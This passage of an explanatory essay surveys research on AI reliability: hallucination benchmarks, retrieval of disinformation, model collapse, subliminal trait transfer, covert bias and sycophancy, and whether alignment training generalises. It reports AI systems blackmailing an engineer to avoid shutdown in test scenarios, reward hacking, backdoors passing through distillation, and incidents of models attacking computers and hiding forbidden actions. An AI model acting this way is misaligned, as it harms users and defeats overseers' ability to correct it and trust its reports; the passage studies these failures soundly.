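The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two thirds, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the checked version lower. When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.) Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

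The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful remedy. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from such scores, since developers can also train for other goals. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. The model has to infer this from the question.

### How often current models guess

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. A model's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8.

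A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

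Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Fable 5.2, so when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate while answering few questions correctly. One that got 10 questions right and 4 wrong and declined 86 would also have a rate of about 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B comes third on this measure, with 8%.

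Developers can therefore improve one figure at the expense of another. When Anthropic tested its models on factual questions they had to answer from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which another 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

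A wrong answer does less harm if the model says how likely it is to be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81, and one that is 50% sure scores 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right.

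Models also guess when a question leaves out information they need. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models questions that did not specify what they referred to. The models asked for clarification in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest as if nothing were missing. The wording of these answers did not show that they were guesses. Each model asked for clarification in between 31.7% and 35.9% of cases, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one developer.

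### Looking things up

Retrieval adds search results or database entries to the prompt, so the model no longer has to guess a birthday that appears on a retrieved page. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built entirely from the training data could help, since a network may fail to reproduce facts it has seen. Models sometimes add claims that the retrieved text does not support, even when told to use only that text, but software can compare the answer with the text and discard those claims.

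Retrieval reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for guessing will still guess when the search finds nothing. Retrieval also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters. Some questions, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it, have no available answer, so Kalai and colleagues expect that accuracy will never reach 100%.

When the search does find something, the model's answer depends on whether the page is accurate. Error-free training data doesn't protect against a false page, because the page enters through the prompt. Some propagandists may be trying to exploit this on a large scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.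 NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately flooding the web with articles to influence AI systems.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, based on a smaller test of four chatbots. In that test, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references came up mainly on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in the available information. The percentages from the two studies are not comparable, partly because some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false story was true or asked for help spreading it.

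The explanations are also compatible, since a propagandist can deliberately choose subjects that nobody else covers. NewsGuard's explanation is about what the network intends, while the other is about why a search returns its pages. This difference matters more for the remedy. A developer can block the Pravda sites by name, but on a neglected subject the search may then find nothing reliable. The chatbot would need better reporting to draw on or the ability to say that it doesn't know.

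## Do flaws build up when models learn from other models' text?

A chatbot's false answer can end up on a website, where a developer may collect it to train another model. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran an AI detector on pages from the Internet Archive. The detector classified about 35% of the websites newly published by mid-2025 as written by AI or with its help. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (July 2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship in over a third of English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew says are about 10% to 15% of the total.

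A web crawl also picks up older pages, so the share of AI text is lower in a new corpus than among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues put it at 10% of the English pages they sampled. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Both teams used Common Crawl, but Visokay's team corrected for the detectors' mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer who favours well-known sources will collect less AI text.

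Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output, called synthetic data. OpenAI lists it among the training material for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic used it for Claude Fable 5. One common method is to have a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that small models trained on a mix of original pages and the best kinds of rewrite did better on standard tests than models trained only on curated web text. Mixes with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat that baseline, but some original text remained essential. A faithful rewrite keeps any false claims in the original and may give them the tone of a textbook.

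### How repeated copying loses variety

When each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, the models can lose variety and accuracy, which is usually called model collapse. A simple statistical case shows why. We start with a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. We draw 100 values from it and fit a new curve using their mean and their variance, the average squared distance from that mean. Then we draw 100 values from the new curve, fit another, and repeat.

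The mean of a sample lies at the centre of that sample, so the values are, on average, slightly closer to it than to the true mean. The fitted curve is therefore a little too narrow. With n values per generation,

expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

For n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample mean differs slightly from the previous one. If the centre stayed in place, values three or more of the original standard deviations away from it would go from appearing about once in 370 draws to less than once in a million.

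Statisticians often divide by 99 instead of 100 when they estimate the variance, which removes this bias. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero. The average stays constant only because the variance temporarily becomes very large in a few runs.

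Collapse is slow when the samples are large. With a million values per generation, the expected variance would fall by only about 0.01% in 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues also studied a simple model that learns only how often each word occurs. A word that appears 1,000 times in the original corpus has at least a 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations, but for a word that appears once, they guarantee only about a 1% chance. Something similar probably applies to facts, so a birthday mentioned once would disappear long before a fact mentioned often, such as the capital of Australia.

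### Replacing text and adding to it

The best-known experiment on model collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic corpus as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this corpus, used that model to generate another corpus, and repeated the process.

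Rare material disappeared from the models' output first. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also began to produce text that it would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

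Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old web text remains available when a new model appears. They trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

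They also proved a result for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. By generation i, the newest batch is only 1/i of the accumulated data, so a mistake in that batch moves the next model by about 1/i and adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The table sets the first model's error to 1.

| What each new model trains on | Error added by generation i | Total after 10 generations | Total after 100 |
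|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the newest synthetic data, in growing amounts | about 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All the data so far, real and synthetic | at most about 1/i² | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last total never exceeds about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. The middle row shows that using more synthetic data slows the growth of the error but does not stop it.

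A limit on the average error doesn't guarantee that rare details survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with models that generate faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The error also kept rising, though slowly. Their test of language models was mild, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in simple language with few rare facts to lose.

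### The dispute since then

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser's team, which included Schaeffer, said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in commercial models, but they do expect some loss of rare material, which may affect minorities most. They say nobody knows how much will be lost.

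*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* is more pessimistic, arguing that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in its model of systems that learn from one another, a system can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the source of that data is stable.

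The most relevant new theory deals with a developer who keeps collecting a mixture of human and AI text and can't tell them apart. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) returns to the normal distribution but adds some fresh real values to each batch. It proves that the fitted curve eventually converges on the true one if the real share stays above some fixed level, however small, though this may take a long time. The estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, but above half, it improves more slowly as the synthetic share rises. The paper's recursion implies that when 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much.

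All these results measure how closely a model matches the original data, not whether its output is true. If a misconception is common in the original corpus and its correction is rare, copying will tend to preserve the misconception and lose the correction. So a popular falsehood can become more common even while the average error stays low. There is little evidence yet that this is happening across the web. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were more alike in meaning than other sites, but found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a small effect.

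Developers can limit the build-up of errors by checking synthetic text against something other than the model that wrote it, as Reflection did for its Beam model. Such checks are routine in later training but not in all pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a corpus with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, most of which the developers did not verify. They neither compared the mathematics solutions with reference answers nor ran the code, because strict filtering would have removed too much varied text.

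### Traits that leave no trace in the text

A model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
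2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often becomes more likely to name cats than before. One proposed explanation is that raising the probability of one token in a model also changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens. The instruction about cats would then slightly alter which numbers the teacher picks, and a student with the same weights would become more likely to name cats as it learned to pick those numbers.

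The same numbers would have different associations in a different model. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between a Qwen model and an Olmo model in both directions and found none. Teacher and student apparently need to start from the same model, or at least very similar ones.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights and needs less computing power, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the background instructions in the prompt. One Qwen model originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to as much as 50.4% with the same instructions as in training, but to no more than 13.1% without them.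 Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in some OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the same limits apply there.

More serious traits can also pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack both transferred, although these results too were sensitive to the exact setup. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through eight new kinds of task, but the strength of the effect varied oddly. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

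A filter that checks text for unwanted content cannot find any in a list of numbers. Ordinary prose is no safer, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), in which student models learned from faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred dolphins. The share of students' answers naming dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to this preference, and by 18 when the text contradicted it. Stricter checks on the content therefore would not have helped. A developer could instead record which model wrote each text and test that model for unwanted traits, or choose a teacher from an unrelated family. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also describes a method that detected and blocked the transfer without harming performance on the task.

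The danger is greatest when a company fine-tunes one version of a model on another version's answers. Web text comes from many different models and people, so a trait that needs a shared starting model is less likely to spread through it. These experiments tested preferences, skills and tendencies, and they don't show that a specific false claim can pass through unrelated text.

### A right to uncontaminated text

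If AI text does damage later corpora, companies that collected human writing before 2022 have something their competitors can't easily obtain. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments value for its low radioactivity. They worry that a few established companies could shut out newcomers, and suggest several remedies:

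- Holders of large uncontaminated datasets would have to give access to anyone with a demonstrable need, at a price based on reasonable costs.
- A trustee, perhaps an international organisation, would store the surviving data from before 2022 and add newer text that it could verify as uncontaminated.
- A global fund would collect royalties when developers train on the data, and pass some of the money to the main contributors.

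Existing law offers newcomers little help in getting access to data. Under European competition law, a newcomer would usually have to prove that the data's holder dominates the market and is abusively blocking access without justification. The holder could cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy. Even if the newcomer won, the court would have to decide whether to give it a copy of the data or only let it train models where the data is stored. Germany created a special rule for access to data in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective, perhaps because suing a large company can take years and young companies rarely plan for that.

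Burden and colleagues acknowledge that hackers could steal private information from a central store or contaminate it, and that its trustee would have to stay independent and well funded for decades. A few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor, so one successful intrusion could affect every model trained on the store. The trustee would also struggle to verify new material, because AI detectors make mistakes and anyone can change the date on a file.

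The case for compulsory access is weaker if mixing in real text prevents the worst forms of collapse. Newcomers can also already download old public pages from Common Crawl's open archive. The material they lack is mostly private, such as emails and messages, and the privacy objection is strongest there. Text from before 2022 also contains errors.

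## Can later training correct what a model absorbed?

Post-training gives developers a second chance to address flaws that data curation missed. It can correct a false claim only if some information about the truth enters at this stage, and where that information comes from depends on the method.

### Where each method gets its information

In imitation, the simplest method, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same penalty as in pretraining. People write some of these answers and other models write many of them, so the model learns both the writers' knowledge and their mistakes. Even a million examples cover only a small fraction of the facts in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The model mostly learns how to answer from them, such as by replying to a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

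Developers can also have people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, usually according to this rule:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose A 88% of the time, A's score is about 2 points higher than B's. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

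old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 40% of the time and Sydney 60% of the time, and β is 1.

| How the raters choose | Canberra before training | Canberra after training |
|---|---|---|
| They look it up, and choose Canberra 88% of the time | 40% | 83% |
| They don't know, and guess | 40% | 40% |
| They share the misconception, and choose Sydney 88% of the time | 40% | 8% |

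Ratings can therefore pass on only what the raters know or take the trouble to check.

Some developers write down principles and have a model apply them, for example by rewriting draft answers to fit the principles or picking whichever of two answers fits them better. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is about 20,000 words long. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses it in training both on examples and with rewards. But a principle such as "be honest" doesn't supply facts about Australia. The model that applies it gets its facts from its own corpus, so it may share the misconceptions of the model it is correcting.

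Training needs no rater when software can check the model's work. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, and the software rewards it if the answer matches a known one, the proof is valid or the program passes its tests.

### A standard outside the corpus

The strongest case that post-training can correct absorbed flaws comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on what the training data contains. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules, so it rejects a faulty proof even if thousands of web pages repeat it.

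A model can also use such a checker to surpass the people whose text it learned from. If it solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. The checker identifies the successful attempts, so no person has to know the solution. Training on those attempts makes similar reasoning more likely, which lets the model solve harder problems.

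But Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions as written. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Tests of computer programs are weaker, since a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. Models sometimes learn to exploit such gaps to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

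Many subjects have no comparable check:

- **History.** Nobody can rerun the events, and the surviving records may all repeat one mistake.
- **Medicine.** A clinical trial can test a treatment, but it takes years and often leaves room for doubt.
- **Private lives.** The only record of a birthday may be in a family's papers.
- **Politics.** People often disagree about what evidence would settle a question, as well as about the answer.
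- **Judgements of character.** No program can work out whether a stranger is honest or lazy.

A developer can still reward a model in these fields for matching a reference answer. But a person or another model has to write the reference, and any mistakes in it become part of the training.

### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Judgements of character also provide some of the best evidence that post-training can hide a flaw without removing it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in Standardized American English. They then asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. For each adjective, they calculated

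association = average of log [p(adjective | African American English) / p(adjective | Standardized American English)]

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with speakers of African American English. Words like "lazy" and "stupid" had high scores. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models chose much more favourable words.

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standardized American English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

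Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained further on human ratings. GPT-3.5 showed less open prejudice, but its prejudice against African American English had not clearly changed. They concluded that this training teaches models to conceal racism that remains underneath.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on newer models in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. All the models linked speakers of regional German dialects with negative traits and made decisions that reflected those associations. But in these tests, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in that dialect. A plausible reason is that developers have worked much harder to suppress open prejudice about race than open prejudice about speakers of German dialects.

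Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They tested eight models whose developers had trained them to follow human values, and which did well when asked about prejudice directly. One test, adapted from psychology, asked a model to pair each word in a list with one of two names. Suppose the names are Ben and Julia, and the list has eight words about work and eight about home. The score is

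bias = (share of Ben's words that are about work) + (share of Julia's words that are about home) − 1

If the model assigns Ben six work words and one home word, and Julia two work words and seven home words, the score is 6/7 + 7/9 − 1, or about 0.63. The score is 0 if the model shows no lean and 1 if it follows the stereotype completely. Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, Bai and colleagues found widespread bias like that in society.

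In the second test, models chose between people, for example by deciding which of two job candidates should be a supervisor and which a clerk, and their choices often followed the same stereotypes. This result is harder to dismiss than the word pairings, because one could object that a model pairing words is only repeating a stereotype it has read about, as a sociologist might.

### Is post-training a thin wrapper?

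A common explanation for such results is that post-training leaves the knowledge and associations from pretraining unchanged and only teaches the model to play a polite character. If so, old flaws should return when a little more training disturbs that character, or when a prompt describes a situation that post-training didn't cover.

Later training can correct a model, but the correction can be undone and may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which a small amount of good data was enough to align a model, and a few examples of ordinary tasks were enough to undo its safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted an AI system to do harm. The model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name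 other than Claude. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as its pretraining would suggest.

Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. They also examined several methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

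One reason for this may be that the formula for learning from ratings keeps the old probability as a factor, so an answer that the base model strongly favoured starts with an advantage that the reward has to overcome. Developers include the penalty because without it a model can drift into odd text that happens to earn high scores.

But the wrapper explanation doesn't fit the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, since the models applied many of them in new tasks and maintained them when challenged. If further training can plant a falsehood that deeply, it can presumably plant a correction just as deeply. A change can also reuse old neurons without being shallow, since a model can combine existing parts into a lasting new skill. The corpus also affects how well correction works, since the models trained on some toxic text were easier to make less toxic afterward.

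Some kinds of post-training therefore seem to change a model more than others. Training on a few thousand polite conversations may leave most of its associations unchanged, while training on a large set of documents, or at length on problems with checked answers, can change what it does across many tasks.

### Repairing damage from junk text

Xing and colleagues tested how much damage later training could repair. They further pretrained four small chat models on posts from Twitter (now X). The junk posts were under 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were over 100 tokens and had none of these. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then trained every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

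The models trained on junk posts did worse than those trained on the control posts at reasoning and at finding information in long texts, and they complied with harmful requests more often. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights often answered science questions without working through them first, and this "thought-skipping" accounted for most of its mistakes. The posts' popularity harmed its reasoning more than their shortness did, which is surprising because the number of likes is not part of the text.

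The researchers then tried to repair this model. Asking it to criticise and correct its own reasoning made its answers worse, but criticism from a stronger model helped. They next increased the instruction data to 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the main experiment, and the last shows the gap that remained after the most successful repair.

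| Test of Llama 3 | Original model | After junk | Gap before repair | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with written reasoning (% right) | 77.2 | 57.2 | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Finding information in long texts (score) | 93.9 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Harmful requests (risk score, lower is better) | 61.4 | 88.8 | 27.4 | 17.4 |

The repair closed more than half of the gap on long texts but very little of the gap on reasoning. Additional pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web pages helped less than the instructions did.

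Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has absorbed the damage too deeply for existing instruction tuning to fix, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They chose general-purpose repair data to avoid training the model for the tests, and they did not try a large set of worked reasoning problems, which is the obvious thing to try on a model that skips its reasoning. Some of the damage also came from training on tweets of any kind, since the control posts alone lowered the score on science questions from 77.2 to 72.1. Still, a developer can't assume that a standard round of post-training will undo the damage from earlier training.

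### Learning to agree with the user

Ratings can also add a flaw that did not come from the corpus. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher, and the model becomes more likely to agree with users whether or not they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

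Sycophancy can make a model produce falsehoods even when it has learned the relevant facts. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The models could match these names almost perfectly. The researchers asked them to write a persuasive letter warning people that a drug had new side effects and telling them to take its brand-name or generic equivalent instead. This advice made no sense because both names referred to the same medicine.

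| Model | Refusals out of 50, plain request | Refusals out of 50, with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 3 | at least 33 |

The hints told the model that it could refuse and that it should first recall how the two names were related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused and explained the mistake in 47 cases. The smaller Llama model mostly refused without giving the right reason. Permission to refuse alone raised GPT-4's refusals from none to 32, so lack of knowledge was not the problem in most cases. But a user who doesn't realise that two drugs are the same won't think to add such hints.

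The researchers therefore fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 examples of good refusals. When tested on cancer drugs not in these examples, GPT-4o-mini went from refusing 12 of 100 senseless requests to all of them, and Llama went from 30 to 99. The improvement also carried over to singers, writers and places with two names, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

Training a model to resist false premises can also make it resist true ones. When Chen, Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 reasonable requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and Llama only 12. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained why they refused, but an explanation might not satisfy a hospital that needed to send out a recall notice. With only 20 requests, the true rate of wrongful refusals is uncertain.

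All five models are now old. The experiment also included no base models for comparison, so it doesn't prove that ratings caused the problem. A base model might well have written the letter too, by continuing the text.

### Does the correction carry over?

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so the value of post-training depends on how far its effects carry over to new situations. Three Anthropic reports from 2026 are relevant to this question.

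In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported on attempts to correct a failure that they trace largely to the training corpus. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer when placed in a fictional company that planned to shut them down. The team thinks the models learned what to expect of AI systems partly from science fiction. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

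| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in very similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the most efficient, although they looked least like the test, since the user had the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The quality of the discussion was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

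Training on scenarios that resembled the test was also less useful than the table suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In very different situations, though, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, which resemble pretraining text more than conversations. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in another the improvement lasted through later training with rewards. They warn that none of these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training tasks encouraged it. The scenarios test conduct, so they don't show that training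 on good advice about ethics would correct a medical misconception or a prejudice about dialect.

The second report, from August, comes closer to those flaws. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. Among them were sycophancy, social bias, claims that a given source doesn't support, and confident answers where the model should show doubt. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and trained the small model for about half an hour at a time, for up to 48 hours in total. They worked to improve three to five benchmarks, each scored by

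share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to close some of the gap on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 60%.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For social bias, the agents practised on tasks such as writing reference letters for men and women, and the unseen test was to write a scene about two people with different occupations. These tasks are closer to Bai and colleagues' tests of hidden bias than to direct questions about prejudice.

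The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, whose proposals covered seven of the failures. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

About three quarters of the agents' methods used text that the small model had written itself, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. Much of the improvement probably came from making better use of what the small model had already learned. Such methods may therefore help with sycophancy, where the model often has the right answer and abandons it, but they are less likely to correct a false claim that the corpus never contradicted.

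The small models' scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although the tests were too small to rule out chance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The result did not generalise when the agents worked on a single benchmark.

By December, Anthropic's tone was more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also described real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can reason more without writing it down, which makes such problems harder to catch by reading their output.

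Lindsey was explaining the team's priorities, not reporting an experiment, so the statement includes no failure rate. But it draws on experience with newer models than those Kutasov and colleagues used, and it doesn't contradict their results. They also found that training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, the obvious approach, generalised poorly. Their successes came from carefully written material that explained the reasons for good behaviour, and they are unsure why some of it worked. The evidence suggests that post-training can generalise, but developers can't yet predict when it will.

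Better measurement would help, but it may be hardest to get where it matters most. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could lead people to believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. In the August study, public benchmarks for the ten failures were available to correct the agents' mistakes, but no such benchmark exists for a prejudice against a dialect until somebody suspects it and writes a test.

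## Can bias be removed without distorting the truth, and who decides?

Anyone who writes a test for prejudice has to decide what the right answers are. If a model gives a false picture of a group, the right answer is the factual one, and removing the bias makes the model more accurate. If the model accurately describes an unjust state of affairs, somebody has to choose whether it should describe the world as it is or act on an idea of how the world should be.

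### False stereotypes and accurate statistics

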